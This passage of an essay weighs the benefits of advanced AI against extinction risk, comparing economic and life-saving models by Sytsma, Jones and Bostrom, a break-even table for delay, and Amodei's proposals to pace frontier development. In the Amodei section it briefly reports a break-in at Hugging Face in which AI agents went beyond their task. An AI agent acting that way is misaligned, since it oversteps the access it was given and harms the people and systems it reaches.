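That difference is still big and hard to reconcile with Aguirre's "almost everything", but it mostly follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma himself says that the model defines Tool World as limited by the number of people. He also assumes that agents are safe and can substitute perfectly for human workers, and that the change causes no lasting unemployment or unrest. Tool World contains only narrow systems, so neither world includes a general predictor such as Scientist AI.

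The size of the economy is also a poor measure of medical progress. A cheap pill that cured Alzheimer's disease would do enormous good but might hardly raise output, because most patients have retired.

In the simulations, most of the benefit from agents came only when they had almost completely taken over research. By 2045, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World if agents made up at least 90% of researchers, but only marginally faster if they made up less than a quarter. If this is right, a country that let agents do a tenth of its research would accept some of the risk for very little extra growth.

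Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for the lost growth until 2045. The answer was 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's output, with the lower figure for people who strongly dislike risk. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion, or roughly $94,000 per person. American government agencies usually value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, Tool World would be worth choosing if it lowered each person's chance of being killed by AI by

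$$\frac{94{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The higher figure gives about 2.2 points. If agents kept their growth advantage after 2045, the required value would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output, or about 2 to 6 points. On these numbers, someone who thinks agents carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and that tools would remove most of it should prefer Tool World, even though Sytsma designed the comparison to show how much agents might be worth.

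### Weighing lives against lives

The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *The costs of caution* (2023) that AI able to do researchers' work could bring cures forward by decades. If she is right, slowing it down means that people it could have saved will die, which is harder to accept than lost growth.

The economist Charles Jones analysed a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of human extinction every year, and society decides how long to use it before switching it off. Let $g$ be the growth rate with AI and $\delta$ the yearly risk. Society should stop when

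$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, $v$ rises, because another car adds little to a comfortable life but death would take all of it away.

Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. People should keep using AI until $v$ reaches 10. If the satisfaction they get from consumption rises with its logarithm, this takes 40 years, and by then they will have accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. If the satisfaction from extra consumption falls faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of 4%. Economists consider both values of risk aversion plausible, so we can't tell from the model which policy is right.

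The result changes again if AI also saves lives, for example by curing diseases. According to the summary of Jones's work in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), people should then tolerate a much higher total risk than they would for wealth alone. They would be weighing lives against lives, and lives don't lose their value as people get richer.

### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the risks of advanced AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His new paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if only their own lives matter. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

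In his simplest example, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live for about another 1,400 years. If it had a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, building it would lengthen the average life as long as

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

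The alternative to building it now is to make it safer first. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk at a constant rate $r$. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the risk afterwards, 1 in 1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger every year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ about 19%. Starting from a 20% chance that everyone dies, people should then wait only eight months. A longer wait would cost the average person a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and would reduce the danger from AI by only about 2 percentage points.

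Bostrom's model gives everybody the same 2.5% yearly risk of death, which is too high for a short wait. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, whereas the actual 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most deaths occur in old age, and most people alive today could wait ten years with little danger. With the real death rate, the same formula puts $P^*$ at about 6%, which would take roughly ten years of safety research to reach. Under these assumptions, the case for launching within months comes largely from the model's simplified death rate.

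Bostrom then accounts for a preference for the near future, a better quality of life after success, and people's dislike of gambling with their lives. The best waiting time is still usually between zero and a few years. He favors reaching AGI quickly and pausing once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, since researchers could then test the real system.

One of Bostrom's results supports building tools first, because fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI if medicine were better. Suppose that, within five years, treatments developed without AGI cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. But if tools did produce such treatments, Aguirre's longer wait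 would be much easier to defend, even to people who care only about those now alive.

Bostrom's biggest omission is future generations, which he leaves out deliberately. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that an analysis of extinction risk from a wider perspective "might never get done". In 2003, he had shown that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future people counted. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) also took a broader view and still found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but worried that people who mainly want to survive themselves would accept a higher risk.

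The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Hurrying would impose the risk on a healthy 20-year-old largely for the benefit of others. Not everyone with more to gain wants to hurry, either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent, partly because he would like to live to 65.

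### A break-even example

The main disagreements are easier to see in a simpler calculation. About 60 million people die each year, and 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some future AI could prevent 10% of deaths. Delaying it by a year then costs 6 million lives. If extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

$$\frac{6 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.07 \text{ percentage points}$$

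The threshold depends on what people expect from AI and whose lives they count.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.073 |
| Tools provide half the benefit without delay | 3 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.037 |
| The delayed AI could prevent every death | 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.73 |
| Each preventable death costs 15 years of life, and extinction costs 40 years per person | 90 million ÷ 328 billion life-years | 0.027 |
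| Ten future people count for each living person | 6 million ÷ 90.2 billion | 0.007 |
| Delay has only a one-in-four chance of lowering the risk | 0.073 ÷ 0.25 | 0.29 (if it works) |

Tools halve the threshold only if they are available in time. A law that delayed both the tools and AGI, as a broad cap on computing power might, would remove that advantage.

People who expect as much from AI as Bostrom does should ask for a threshold about ten times higher. They should also reject the figure of 15 years of life per death, because somebody saved at 80 might live for centuries. But if future people count fully, the deaths during a one-year delay barely affect the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from existing is the same kind of loss as killing them.

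Delay could also make AI more dangerous, for example if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it. Suppose that there is a 60% chance that a year's delay lowers the extinction risk by 0.2 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04 \text{ percentage points}$$

This isn't enough to justify the delay in the original example. It is just enough if tools provide half the benefit.

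Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move to countries that cooperate less. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. He gives no probabilities, and these risks count more against a badly designed pause than against delay itself. But anyone who proposes a delay has to explain what will make AI safer during the extra time.

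### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also repeats his claim that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder changed his mind because AI has begun to help build its successors and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed what agents can do when they go beyond their task. He expects that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents of that kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", because researchers could use the time to study and test existing models.

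If "greatly" means that each year of delay lowers extinction risk by even one percentage point, the delay would be worthwhile in every row of the table. But Amodei gives no such figure, and much of the harm he describes is less severe than extinction. His plan, which stops short of a halt, would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate safety standards and the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then seek agreement with other governments.

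In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the risk as given. It also means that a delay achieves very little if developers change nothing during it.

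Anthropic then promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly little and compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Over six more generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a small first step.

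Like the rule, a longer delay could hold back only the use of new models to improve AI, so that hospitals and drug companies could use them at once. This would lead to far fewer deaths than keeping new models from everyone. Slower AI research would still make patients wait longer for whatever later models could do, but those models also carry the greatest risks.

### Whether safe benefits help countries agree

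Several governments and companies would have to hold back agents together, whereas the break-even example assumes a single decision-maker for the whole world. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will be easier if those governments and companies can still get many of AI's benefits. For example, a health minister would have less reason to oppose a limit on agents if the country's laboratories could keep using AlphaFold and similar tools.

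But governments also want AI for military and economic power, and tools that help doctors don't reduce that incentive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto Romero describes the reactions to Amodei's first essay. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it. President Trump refused and China's state-run *Global Times* objected, both for reasons unrelated to cures. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

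Aguirre also argues, to leaders who want power, that no country can control superintelligence, so the winner of a race would hand its power to the machine. A government that believed this would have much less reason to race. Its main remaining objection to holding back might be the loss of medical benefits, which tools could help to overcome. The political argument for tools therefore works best on people who already accept that AGI is dangerous.

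It may be more useful with voters. Aguirre says large majorities of the public want slower and more careful AI development. That support could fall if people thought a limit would deprive them of a cancer treatment. Researchers could test this in a survey by asking people whether they would support a ban on highly autonomous general AI, and telling a random half of them that medical AI tools would stay legal. If support were clearly higher in that half, Bengio would have some evidence for his hope.

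People can also use the promise of cures to justify a race. Aguirre notes that people who pursue superintelligence often say they want to cure all diseases. Bostrom writes that the models in his paper don't support any particular policy by themselves, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, introduced the paper with the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

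Competition makes this argument more persuasive. If rivals will build AGI anyway, a company can say that holding back would delay the cures without making anyone safer. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Amodei as arguing roughly this in an essay published in January 2026. Amodei's call for coordination in September was partly an attempt to get out of that position, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to rivals.

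Successful tools might make the race more popular, too. After AlphaFold, it is easy to tell voters that more powerful AI would cure more diseases, and few will ask whether it is the same kind of AI. Labels such as the US Department of Energy's "Super Intelligence" make the difference harder to see. Advocates of restraint could counter this by explaining what kind of system was used, and whether it needed any autonomy, each time AI contributes to a treatment.

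Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from civilian laboratories into military ones. A ban on general agents with the same exemption would stop hospitals and universities from using them but let weapons laboratories continue, even though their uses are among the most dangerous.
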